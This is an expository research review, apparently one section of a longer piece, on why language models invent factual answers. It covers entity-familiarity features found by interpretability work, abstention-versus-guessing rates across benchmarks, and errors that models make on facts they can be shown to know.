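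Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit the Karpathy example, because Claude evidently associated him with deep learning and picked a famous paper from that field. Claude may also have been able to name one of his papers if asked differently, which would make the mistake an error despite knowledge rather than false familiarity.

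Claude didn't name a correct paper for either man, but it invented an answer for the familiar one and abstained for the other. If this held generally, a larger share of failures would be inventions when the subject is familiar. Two prompts can't establish that, and these two were not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They also doubt that the mechanism amounts to much self-knowledge. Claude may simply be guessing from a name's familiarity whether it can answer, in which case the "known answer" features don't check whether a particular answer is available.

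### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Google's Gemma 2 models, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations $x$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing $x$ accurately and penalises it for using many directions at once. As a result, each direction often represents one recognisable concept, and researchers treat it as a feature. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to its activations.

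Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between. For each feature, they then computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

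$$s_{\text{known}} = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature's score for detecting known entities is the fraction of known entities that activate it minus the fraction of unknown entities that do. Reversing the subtraction gives its score for detecting unknown entities. To find general features, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four types of entity, and the best ones were in the middle layers of the network. One feature for known entities responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while one for unknown entities responded to "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

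These labels describe entities, but whether a model can answer depends on the particular fact requested. A model may recall two facts about a film but not who wrote its music. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could guess some facts about an unknown entity.

The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters, while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, it declined to answer some of them. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost all of them, and adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. Altering the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals. In single examples, steering with the "unknown" direction made the model claim to have no access to LeBron James's birthplace, and steering with the "known"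 direction made it give a date of birth and a baseball career for Wilson Brown, an invented player.

The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also found directions associated with made-up facts about unknown entities, and changed models' behaviour by steering with them. Ferrando and colleagues extracted their features from the base model, before any chat training, so chat training may have repurposed an existing familiarity signal.

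The features also affect recall. Some attention heads, the components that move information between words, carry facts about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. These heads normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced that attention even when the name was known. The same steering can therefore change both how readily the model answers and how well it retrieves the fact.

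Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict wrong answers, using the activations just before the answer and only the questions that the model did not decline. In Gemma 2B IT, an earlier chat model, the best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responded to things that nobody has disclosed or determined, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Wrong answers thus tended to come with stronger internal signs of uncertainty than right ones, but the model still answered. The result covers only films, cities and songs, because the model refused nearly all the questions about players. It does not show what share of the wrong answers came without those signs.

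### Strong pushes and normal activity

Steering can change a model's behaviour without showing how the model normally decides. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, the pushes were about twice as large as the model's entire activation at the point where they were applied, so they may have affected parts of the network that the feature normally doesn't affect.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this with the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The features still distinguished known from unknown entities, with AUROCs of 0.87 for the "known" feature and 0.75 for the "unknown" one. Strong steering also still worked, raising abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But when Che and Li set the "unknown" feature to a value near the top of its normal range at the last token of the entity's name, abstention rose by only 1.5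 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Raising it at that token to the level that steering reaches, which is higher than any they saw in normal use, increased abstention by 12 points.

They also swapped feature values between pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma abstained 28 points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the "unknown" feature's value from the unknown question into the known one reproduced about 12% of that gap, and copying the "known" feature's value reproduced about 5%, but neither effect was clearly different from zero. Che and Li showed that the test can detect effects at normal strength by setting a separate direction, associated with refusing instructions, to a normal value, which raised refusals by 29 points.

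Another of their experiments used two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. The model answered correctly about 11 points more often when the question used the common name. Copying the full activation from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it. The full activation therefore contains information that helps the model answer and that the "known" feature doesn't carry.

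A broader familiarity signal could still be spread over many features. To look for one, Che and Li took the average difference in activations between known and unknown entities as a single direction in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how much of the natural gap in abstention each swap accounted for.

| Swap at the last token of the name | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity given an unknown entity's value: share of the gap reproduced | 89% | 27% |
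| Unknown entity given a known entity's value: share of the gap removed | 7% | 61% |

The second swap makes an unknown name resemble a known one, which is close to an artificial version of the Karpathy error. In Gemma it removed much of the extra abstention. In Llama it had little effect, although making a known name resemble an unknown one produced nearly the usual abstention. Che and Li suggest that later parts of Llama may compensate for a change at a single token. The misfire account therefore has support at normal signal strength in Gemma, while Llama seems to have additional routes to "I don't know".

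### Removing 200 features

The result that fits worst with the idea of a switch comes from a larger model. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Vicentino used Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, to repeat part of Ferrando and colleagues' work. The best single feature again separated known from unknown entities, about as well as simple probes did (AUROC 0.81). But steering with that feature did not change how well the model's refusals matched what it knew.

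Vicentino then removed the 200 highest-ranked features, about 0.3% of the dictionary. This changed the model's behaviour far more than removing 200 random features did, by four to eight standard deviations. On a statistical test alone, that might look like evidence of a mechanism for deciding when to refuse. Having another model judge the answers showed what had actually changed:

| Responses about known entities | Before removal | After removal |
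|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 62% | 77% |
| Right answers | 8% | 0% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two, and presumably consists mostly of refusals. Wrong answers rose by 15 points, while right answers fell by 8 and the remaining responses fell by 7.

With the 200 features removed, the model lost its few right answers but went on answering, which doesn't fit a clean switch between answering and declining. If the features meant "I know this", removing them should have made the model decline more often. If they meant "I don't know this", the model should have answered more often and still got right what it got right before. The features may help both to recall facts and to regulate refusals, much as Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature affected attention to the name. Removing them would then make the model less accurate without making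 it more cautious.

The figures are rates per question asked, so they show that the intervention made errors more frequent. They are weak evidence about ordinary errors, because nobody removes features from a model in normal use. Even before the removal, though, recognising an entity was a very poor guide to knowing the fact asked for, since the model answered correctly on only 8% of the questions about entities classed as known, and wrongly on 62%.

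Removing many features can also damage a model in ways unrelated to familiarity. In *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, Al-Qurashi removed 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. The probability of "basketball" for Jordan fell from 73% to 42%, but removing the same number of random features caused a comparable fall. Vicentino's smaller set of features passed this random-feature check.

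Al-Qurashi also boosted the Jordan features in the Batkin prompt. At double strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3% to 12.5%, overtaking "golf" as the most likely next word. At five times the original strength, the prediction broke down and the top word became "course". Since these features were specific to Jordan's prompt, boosting them may have made Batkin look like Jordan rather than like a familiar person in general. The experiment also used a base model with no tendency to decline, so it tested which word the model would guess rather than whether it would answer.

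### Models that answer by default

Some chat models do not decline by default. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters with questions about athletes, such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." A third of the athletes were famous, a third were real but obscure, and a third were invented. A probe on the activations separated the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Yet only two of the 2,520 answers were refusals and only one was hedged, although 1,680 were about obscure or invented athletes.

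These models had an excellent familiarity signal, but it had almost no effect on whether they declined. Nearly all their failures were inventions for both familiar and unfamiliar names, so counting inventions as a share of failures would show no difference between them. The models were told to answer in one sentence, with no invitation to decline, which may partly explain why they rarely did.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found a less extreme case in Qwen3-1.7B, using 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. (Kazei uses "confabulation" for any wrong answer the model gives instead of declining.) The model declined 147 questions, all about things that happened after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, and got about two-thirds of them wrong. The model therefore seems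 to have declined because a question contained a recent date, not because the subject was unfamiliar.

Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder for features that distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Several marked refusals, but none marked wrong answers in general. On this evidence, Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal, the reverse of the pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests the default depends on the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Results from three small models aren't enough to establish this, but it is consistent with Claude's pickleball guess outside the chat format.

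The explanation for a made-up answer depends on whether the model declines or answers by default. If it declines by default, something has to suppress the refusal before it can invent an answer, plausibly a false signal that the name is familiar. A model that answers by default will invent answers without that signal, even about names that weren't in its training data.

Kazei could control mostly how Qwen3-1.7B began its responses. Pushing the activations towards refusal just before the first word made 29 of 30 wrongly answered questions open with a refusal phrase such as "As of". Only about 30% of the responses ended as refusals, and most of the rest went on to an answer. Forcing the model to begin with such a phrase, without changing its activations, worked about as well. Pushing them away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers but left nearly all the right answers intact.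 Suppressing refusals did not reveal facts the model had been withholding. The decision to decline in this model can therefore be changed fairly independently of whether the model has the fact, unlike in Vicentino's experiment.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at how the two tendencies compete in ten chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the model's scores for possible first tokens:

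$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

$\Delta$ is the highest score of any token that begins an answer minus the highest score of any token that begins an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the models went on to do in about 98% of cases. Because $\Delta$ is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, the researchers could see which components pushed the model towards answering and which towards abstaining.

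Half of their questions had no answer, and on these $\Delta$ was still positive 27% of the time on average. The push towards an answer built up through roughly the first 80% of a model's layers, whether the model ended up answering or abstaining. The two cases separated only after that, with a late push towards abstention that was often too weak to outweigh the push towards an answer. In Claude, the default refusal comes first and familiarity suppresses it. The two accounts need not conflict, since Lindsey and colleagues traced how features influence each other, while Nguyen and colleagues added up direct contributions to the first word.

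Removing the components that favoured abstention made models answer more often, as expected. Removing those that favoured answering also made models answer more often, which their label again would not predict. It flipped 32% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that the "answering" components also carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read the components' separate contributions was 12 points more accurate than $\Delta$ at choosing between answering and abstaining. The approach also worked on models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, with a gain of about 6 points on new question sets. The models therefore contained some of the information needed to abstain, but it had too little influence on the first word. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to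 questions that do have an answer.

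## Do familiar subjects draw more invented answers than unfamiliar ones?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name, its default refusal switched off, and it credited him with a paper he did not write. If this happens often, models should be more likely to make things up about subjects they recognise. But they have also learned more about those subjects, which should make invented answers less likely. Many tests measure only the combined result of these two effects.

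A simple formula separates them. For any group of questions, let $k$ be the share a model answers correctly. Let $g$ be its invention among failures, the share of the *remaining* questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. The rate of wrong answers per question asked is then

$$w = (1-k)\,g$$

Familiarity raises $k$, which lowers $w$. What it does to $g$, the model's readiness to guess, is less obvious.

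### How often models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a close equivalent of $g$ for leading models, based on a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Another asks which version of NumPy, a popular programming library, first let a certain function accept an empty list. The models have no web access, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly.

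A grading model sorts the replies into correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and not attempted ($a$). The benchmark's hallucination rate and its overall index are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate equals $g$, except that it counts partially correct answers as failures but not as inventions. The index subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 test.

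In that test, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. By the formula, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions and Haiku to about 22%. But leaving aside partial answers, 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, about the same as Haiku's 58%. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it declined to answer more often.

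In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the benchmark, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones. On the revised set, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). OpenAI's newest models are at the high end, with 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

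A lack of knowledge doesn't explain these differences. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy on the same questions, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Before the revision, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, at 1%. Its name indicates that it has only about a billion parameters, so it presumably can answer very few questions correctly and declines nearly all the rest. How readily models guess can also change a great deal from one generation to the next. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a rate of 88% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro on the original questions.

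*KGHaluBench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because two of its models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, showed the same breadth of knowledge, each describing 38.8% of the benchmark's entities correctly. Llama declined far more often, so it gave a wrong description for only 30% of the entities, compared with nearly 59% for Gemma. That puts $g$ at about 49% for Llama and 96% for Gemma.

These rates also depend on how graders treat hedged guesses. If a reply includes a disclaimer such as "I don't know" but also names two possible answers, Jackson and colleagues' rules count it as not attempted, while the rules in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) would count it as a hallucination.

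AA-Omniscience gives each model one attempt per question, so a model may know the answers to some of the questions it fails. The benchmark also doesn't compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones. Some of its questions, such as the one about NumPy, ask for an obscure detail of something well known. Models often guess at such details, but the results don't show whether they would guess less often about a library they had barely encountered.

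### Popular and obscure subjects

PopQA (Mallen et al., 2023) popularized estimating a subject's familiarity from its Wikipedia page views. Research in this tradition has found that the rarer a subject is in a model's training data, the more likely the model is to make things up about it. Jung and Gonen call this finding well established in *PhantomBench* (2026), and the theoretical argument from facts seen only once in training also supports it.

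The effect can be very large. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 statements such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", with subjects split into three groups by page views. The model was wrong about 95% of the time for the least popular group and 48% for the most popular, so obscure subjects drew about twice as many wrong answers per question. But a sentence to complete gives the model no natural way to decline, so $g$ was effectively 100% in every group. The experiment therefore shows how knowledge varies with popularity, but not whether readiness to guess does.

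*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and let models decline to answer. It sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty by how central each page is in the web of links between pages, a rough guide to how often the page's content appears in training data. On the harder levels, most of the 13 models declined more often, and the answers they did give were generally wrong more often.

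If a model declines more often on obscure subjects, that doesn't by itself show that familiarity encourages guessing. A model that declined exactly half of the questions it couldn't answer, whatever their subject, would still decline more often on obscure subjects because it knew less about them. To show that $g$ changes, we need to measure how often the model declines only among the questions it can't answer.

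One of Bang and colleagues' models allows this. Llama 3.1 405B had a fairly constant error rate *per answer given* across the levels, about 27% overall, but it gave more right answers on the easier levels. Both can be true only if it attempted more of the easier questions. Its wrong answers per question asked must then have increased as well. With invented figures, suppose it attempted 20% of the hardest questions and 70% of the easiest, and got 27% of its answers wrong each time:

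| Illustration with a constant error rate per answer | Hardest questions | Easiest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 80% | 30% |
| Right | 14.6% | 51.1% |
| Wrong per question asked | 5.4% | 18.9% |
| Wrong answers among failures ($g$) | 6% | 39% |

The actual attempt rates will differ, but the direction follows from the pattern that Bang and colleagues report. On more familiar subjects, this model gave more wrong answers per question, and a larger share of its failures were guesses rather than refusals. GPT-4o, by contrast, declined only about 4% of the questions overall and rarely declined at any level of familiarity, so its wrong answers mostly reflected gaps in its knowledge. The usual finding that models make more errors on obscure subjects therefore holds most firmly for models that rarely decline.

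Newer models vary in the same way. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer more often where correct answers were harder to produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined most on lottery results, where it was least accurate, less on NBA basketball, and least on financial markets, where it was most accurate. Gemini 3 Flash never declined.

The pattern is easier to see with little-known people when the prompt explicitly allows the model to decline. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools, companies and other entities, and told them to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. When asked about gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models usually replied "unknown", and only about one in eight gave a specific, correct fact that the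 prompt had not supplied, compared with 92% for named machine-learning methods.

Li and Shi's question is easier than most because the model can answer with any fact it has about the subject. A model that can give one fact about a famous person passes, even if it can't give the person's birthplace. Li and Shi also asked models to report on their own knowledge, and the reports followed how well known an entity was likely to be rather than what information the particular model had about it. A model that relied on such an estimate would attempt a question about a celebrity's birthplace whether or not it had that fact.

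### Obscure things and things that don't exist

If familiarity encourages guessing, models should decline to answer most often when asked about names they have never encountered. Researchers can guarantee, or nearly guarantee, that a name is new to a model by inventing it. No answer about an invented name can be right, so the useful measure is how often models decline.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the same question templates to test models on invented artworks and research papers and on real but obscure ones, with 50 questions of each type. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists who had exhibited in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and tended to give wrong answers when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works leave faint traces in the training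 data, while invented ones usually leave none. A faint trace would make a model more likely to answer but wouldn't give it enough information to answer correctly.

They also point out that a guess about a real painting has some chance of being right, which gives a model trained for accuracy an incentive to guess. So either incentives or familiarity could explain the result. But even if incentives explain it, the model needs some sign of which painting is real, and not every model seems to have one. Brzezinka found that the familiarity signal in the Polish Bielik models was about the same for obscure real athletes as for invented ones.

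Names assembled from familiar parts are harder for models to reject. Bang and colleagues used two kinds of invented name. They made some by recombining words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, as in the "animal Penapis lusitanica". For others, they had language models think up new businesses, events and products, and confirmed by web search that none existed. They then measured how often a model treated the thing as real:

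| Model | Recombined real names | Newly made-up names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |

Every model in the table accepted recombined names about three to five times as often as names in the other set. We would expect this if familiar pieces can set off a can-answer signal. But the two sets also differ in subject matter, and a model may be more likely to accept an unknown species than an unknown headphone brand. A fair test would use both kinds of name for the same kind of thing.

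Jung and Gonen ran a similar test on a much larger scale. They combined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about invented concepts, rare ones (at most 15 appearances in the collection) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate of declining on invented concepts correlated strongly with the rate on rare ones (0.78) but only weakly with the rate on common ones (0.31).

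Jung and Gonen's correlation is compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that models treat obscure and invented things differently. A correlation shows that two rates rise and fall together, and it would be just as high if models always declined 20 points more often on the invented concepts than on the rare ones. Jung and Gonen's result also covers only how often the models declined, not how often they were right about the rare concepts.

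When models declined to answer a question about a common concept, they were more likely than with rare or invented concepts to accept that it existed and object to the detail requested. For instance, some replied that a common concept had no particular date of origin. Models can therefore recognise a subject and still decline a question about it.

A model can also decline more often on invented names without guessing less about real subjects. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares a family of open Swiss models with their predecessors on Bang and colleagues' tests. The 8-billion-parameter version declined on 87% of newly made-up names, up from 27%, and on 38% of recombined names, up from about 19%. Its wrong answers to short questions about real subjects hardly changed, going from 71.9% to 71.5% of all questions. The 70-billion-parameter version also declined more on invented names, but its wrong answers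 about real subjects rose from 54% to about 60%. A model that has learned to reject names it doesn't recognise may still guess when it recognises the name but lacks the fact.

People show a related tendency. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about personal finance and then how well they knew a list of financial terms, some of them invented. Those who rated their own knowledge highly claimed more familiarity with the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning people that some terms were fictitious did not weaken the link. In another experiment, raising people's opinion of their own geographical knowledge led them to claim more familiarity with places that don't exist. The nearest comparison in Jung and Gonen's tests is between specialised models and their general-purpose counterparts. A legal model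 gave information about invented legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model it was based on. One of two medical models also did worse than its counterpart (76% against 67%), but the other did much better (47% against 90%). Specialised training can thus make models either more or less likely to answer questions about invented terms, but Jung and Gonen, unlike Atir and colleagues, did not measure self-rated expertise.

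### When a familiar association replaces the fact

A familiar subject can also lead a model to recall the wrong fact. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but is strongly associated with Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Researchers call it *knowledge overshadowing* when a better-known fact or association crowds out a rarer one.

Cheang and colleagues, who give the Obama example, tried to separate such errors from guesses that have little to do with the subject. They blocked the model's attention to the subject's name, so that later words couldn't draw on it directly, and measured how much its next-word predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to an association with the subject; otherwise, they classed it as unassociated. In an unassociated error, for example, the name Brenda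 Johnston might lead to "Portland", a plausible American city that the model has no particular reason to connect with her.

For LLaMA-3-8B, the two kinds of error varied with popularity in opposite ways. The first three rows of the table are Cheang and colleagues' figures, and the others follow from them:

| Statements completed by LLaMA-3-8B | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
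| Right | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, by association with the subject | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, unassociated | 94% | 34% |
| All wrong answers per question asked | 95% | 48% |
| Share of wrong answers that came by association | about 1% | about 29% |

The model made half as many errors about popular subjects, but far more of those errors came from something it had learned about the subject. These errors by association were harder to detect because the model's internal activity looked much as it did during correct recall. Detectors that used the model's internal states or its confidence separated them from correct answers with AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with about 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that didn't come from a learned association.

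The cut-off between the two kinds is somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers must also fall below the average shift. Cheang and colleagues also didn't check whether rewording a question would bring out the right answer, so some of the 14% may be errors despite knowledge, where the model has stored the correct city but a stronger association overrides it. Fame alone isn't enough to cause the mistake. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists erred less often when the wrong one was more famous.

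### How both findings can hold

LLaMA-3-8B could not decline to answer in this experiment, but we can combine its knowledge figures with different assumptions about how readily it would guess. Both hypothetical cases below assume that when the model lacks the answer, it guesses more readily about popular subjects.

| Assumed readiness to guess ($g$) | Wrong per question, least popular | Wrong per question, most popular |
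|---|---|---|
| 40% for least popular, 60% for most popular | 38% | 29% |
| 20% for least popular, 60% for most popular | 19% | 29% |

In the first case, obscure subjects still draw more wrong answers per question, because the model knows so little about them. In the second, popular subjects draw more. Popular subjects start to draw more when the model is about twice as likely to guess about them, because it fails on about twice as many questions about obscure ones ($95/48 \approx 2$). Two studies of the first model could therefore reach opposite conclusions, both correct, if one counted wrong answers per question and the other counted guesses among failures.

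On present evidence, obscure subjects usually draw more wrong answers per question, especially from models that seldom decline to answer. When models that decline selectively don't know the answer, they seem more inclined to invent one, rather than decline, if the subject is familiar. The support for this second claim is weaker, resting on the pattern in Llama 3.1 405B, the contrast between obscure and invented works, and recombined names. A direct test would ask for the same kind of fact about famous and obscure subjects, use only facts that the model cannot produce under any of several wordings, and let the model decline. None of these studies did all three.

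Cheang and colleagues note that if users mostly ask about popular subjects, errors by association could make up a substantial part of the hallucinations they see. Suppose 90% of questions are about the most popular group of subjects and 10% are about the least popular. At LLaMA-3-8B's error rates, a question about an obscure subject would be twice as likely to get a wrong answer as one about a popular subject, but about 82% of all wrong answers would still be about popular subjects.

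## How often do models get wrong what they can be shown to know?

Some of the errors in the last section, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, may be errors despite knowledge. To identify one, researchers need a wrong answer and separate evidence that the model knows the correct one. Studies have found that these errors make up from about 5% to 80% of a model's wrong answers. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers accept as evidence of knowledge and in the questions they ask.

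### Known questions under a changed prompt

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested knowledge strictly. They took questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, and had three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer each one six times. One reply was the model's most likely answer, and the other five were sampled with some randomness. A question counted as known if all six replies matched the answer key exactly, and as unknown if none did. At most 5.3% of questions fell in between.

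They then asked the models the known questions again, with a different opening text and one worked example instead of three. Some openings demanded complete accuracy, while others imitated a nervous person asking for help. Another told a story, with spelling mistakes, about two students who need only 50% to pass a hard exam and are better off guessing than leaving a blank. The last group resembled ordinary chatbot instructions, such as "do not speculate".

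After these changes, the models got 3.7% to 6.4% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7.1% to 13.9% of the known Natural Questions questions. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the opening included an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

The content of the opening made little difference to the error rate. Gemma-2-9B got 4.0% of known TriviaQA questions wrong when told to be accurate and 4.2% when given the exam story. But different openings led to errors on different questions. Of the known questions that a model got wrong under at least one of two kinds of opening, it got only 29% to 47% wrong under both. Two models also tended to fail on different questions, even though they knew mostly the same ones. The errors therefore don't come from a fixed set of tricky questions. Almost any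 change to the prompt seems to make a model answer a few percent of known questions incorrectly.

Simhi and colleagues used steering to check that their labels reflected a real difference. They averaged the activations at the end of wrong answers ($H$) and of right answers ($F$), and shifted the model's activations $E$ from the first average towards the second:

$$E' = E + \alpha(F - H)$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. Since the shift contains no information about the question, it should help mainly when the model already has the fact. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and about 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This difference supports the known and unknown labels, but the shift doesn't separate the two groups cleanly, because most errors on known questions remained and the model either had the answers to some "unknown" questions or guessed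 them correctly after the shift.

### About one error in ten

The rates above cover only questions that the model knew. To find what share of *all* wrong answers were errors despite knowledge, we also need to know how many questions the model never got right. The table gives this share for Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary chatbot instructions. The first, second and fourth rows are Simhi and colleagues' figures, and the others follow from them.

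| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Known: right six times out of six | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| Wrong after the prompt changed, among known questions | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| Wrong despite knowledge, among all questions | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Never right | 30.6% | 64.4% |
| Share of wrong answers given despite knowledge | about 10% | about 5% |

On TriviaQA, about one in ten of the model's errors was on a question it could be shown to know the answer to. On Natural Questions, the model got such questions wrong twice as often, but these mistakes made up only half as large a share of its errors because there were many more questions it didn't know the answer to.

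This calculation assumes that the model would still get the never-right questions wrong after the prompt changed. It also leaves out the in-between questions. If the model got all of those wrong and we counted every one as an error despite knowledge, the TriviaQA share would rise to about 18%.

The model's inability to decline to answer matters more. Simhi and colleagues counted any reply that didn't match the answer key as a hallucination, so every unknown question added to the errors. If the model had declined nine out of ten of the TriviaQA questions it never got right, and handled the known ones as before, wrong answers from ignorance would fall to about 3.1% of all questions. Slightly more than half of the remaining errors would then be on questions where the model knew the answer.

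### How certain are models when they get a known fact wrong?

A model that has a fact may still show no sign that it can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured both whether a model had the fact and whether it showed such a sign, for the same answers. They used the same test of six correct replies, this time with base and chat versions of the models, and then changed the opening to either the exam story or a schoolchild's request for help with a big project.

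They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they took equal numbers of wrong answers $H$ and right answers $F$ and chose the threshold that misclassified the fewest:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Bigl(\#\{i : C(H_i) > t\} + \#\{j : C(F_j) < t\}\Bigr)$$

$C$ is the certainty of an answer, so the first count is the number of wrong answers the model was certain of, and the second is the number of right answers it was uncertain of. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers made the test stricter, because the natural mix, which was mostly right answers, had led to lower thresholds and more wrong answers above them.

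Certainty exceeded the threshold in 10% to 40% of the errors on known questions. The paper calls these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". *HACK* found a similar range, 9% to 43%, with 56 ordinary openings. In both papers, right answers had higher certainty overall than wrong ones.

By these thresholds, most errors despite knowledge therefore occurred when the signal was off. The model had the fact but answered hesitantly. These errors show that ignorance isn't the only cause of wrong answers, but they support the misplaced-confidence explanation less than they first appear to, because in most cases the model didn't "think it knew" the answer.

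Confident errors on known questions were also rare in absolute terms. With the schoolchild's request, Mistral-7B got 691 known TriviaQA questions wrong and 18,916 right, an error rate of 3.5%. About a fifth of those errors passed the threshold on first-token probability, or roughly 7 in every 1,000 known questions. The chat version got about 7.5% wrong. About a fifth of its errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9, while the top fifth of the base model's errors started at about 0.5.

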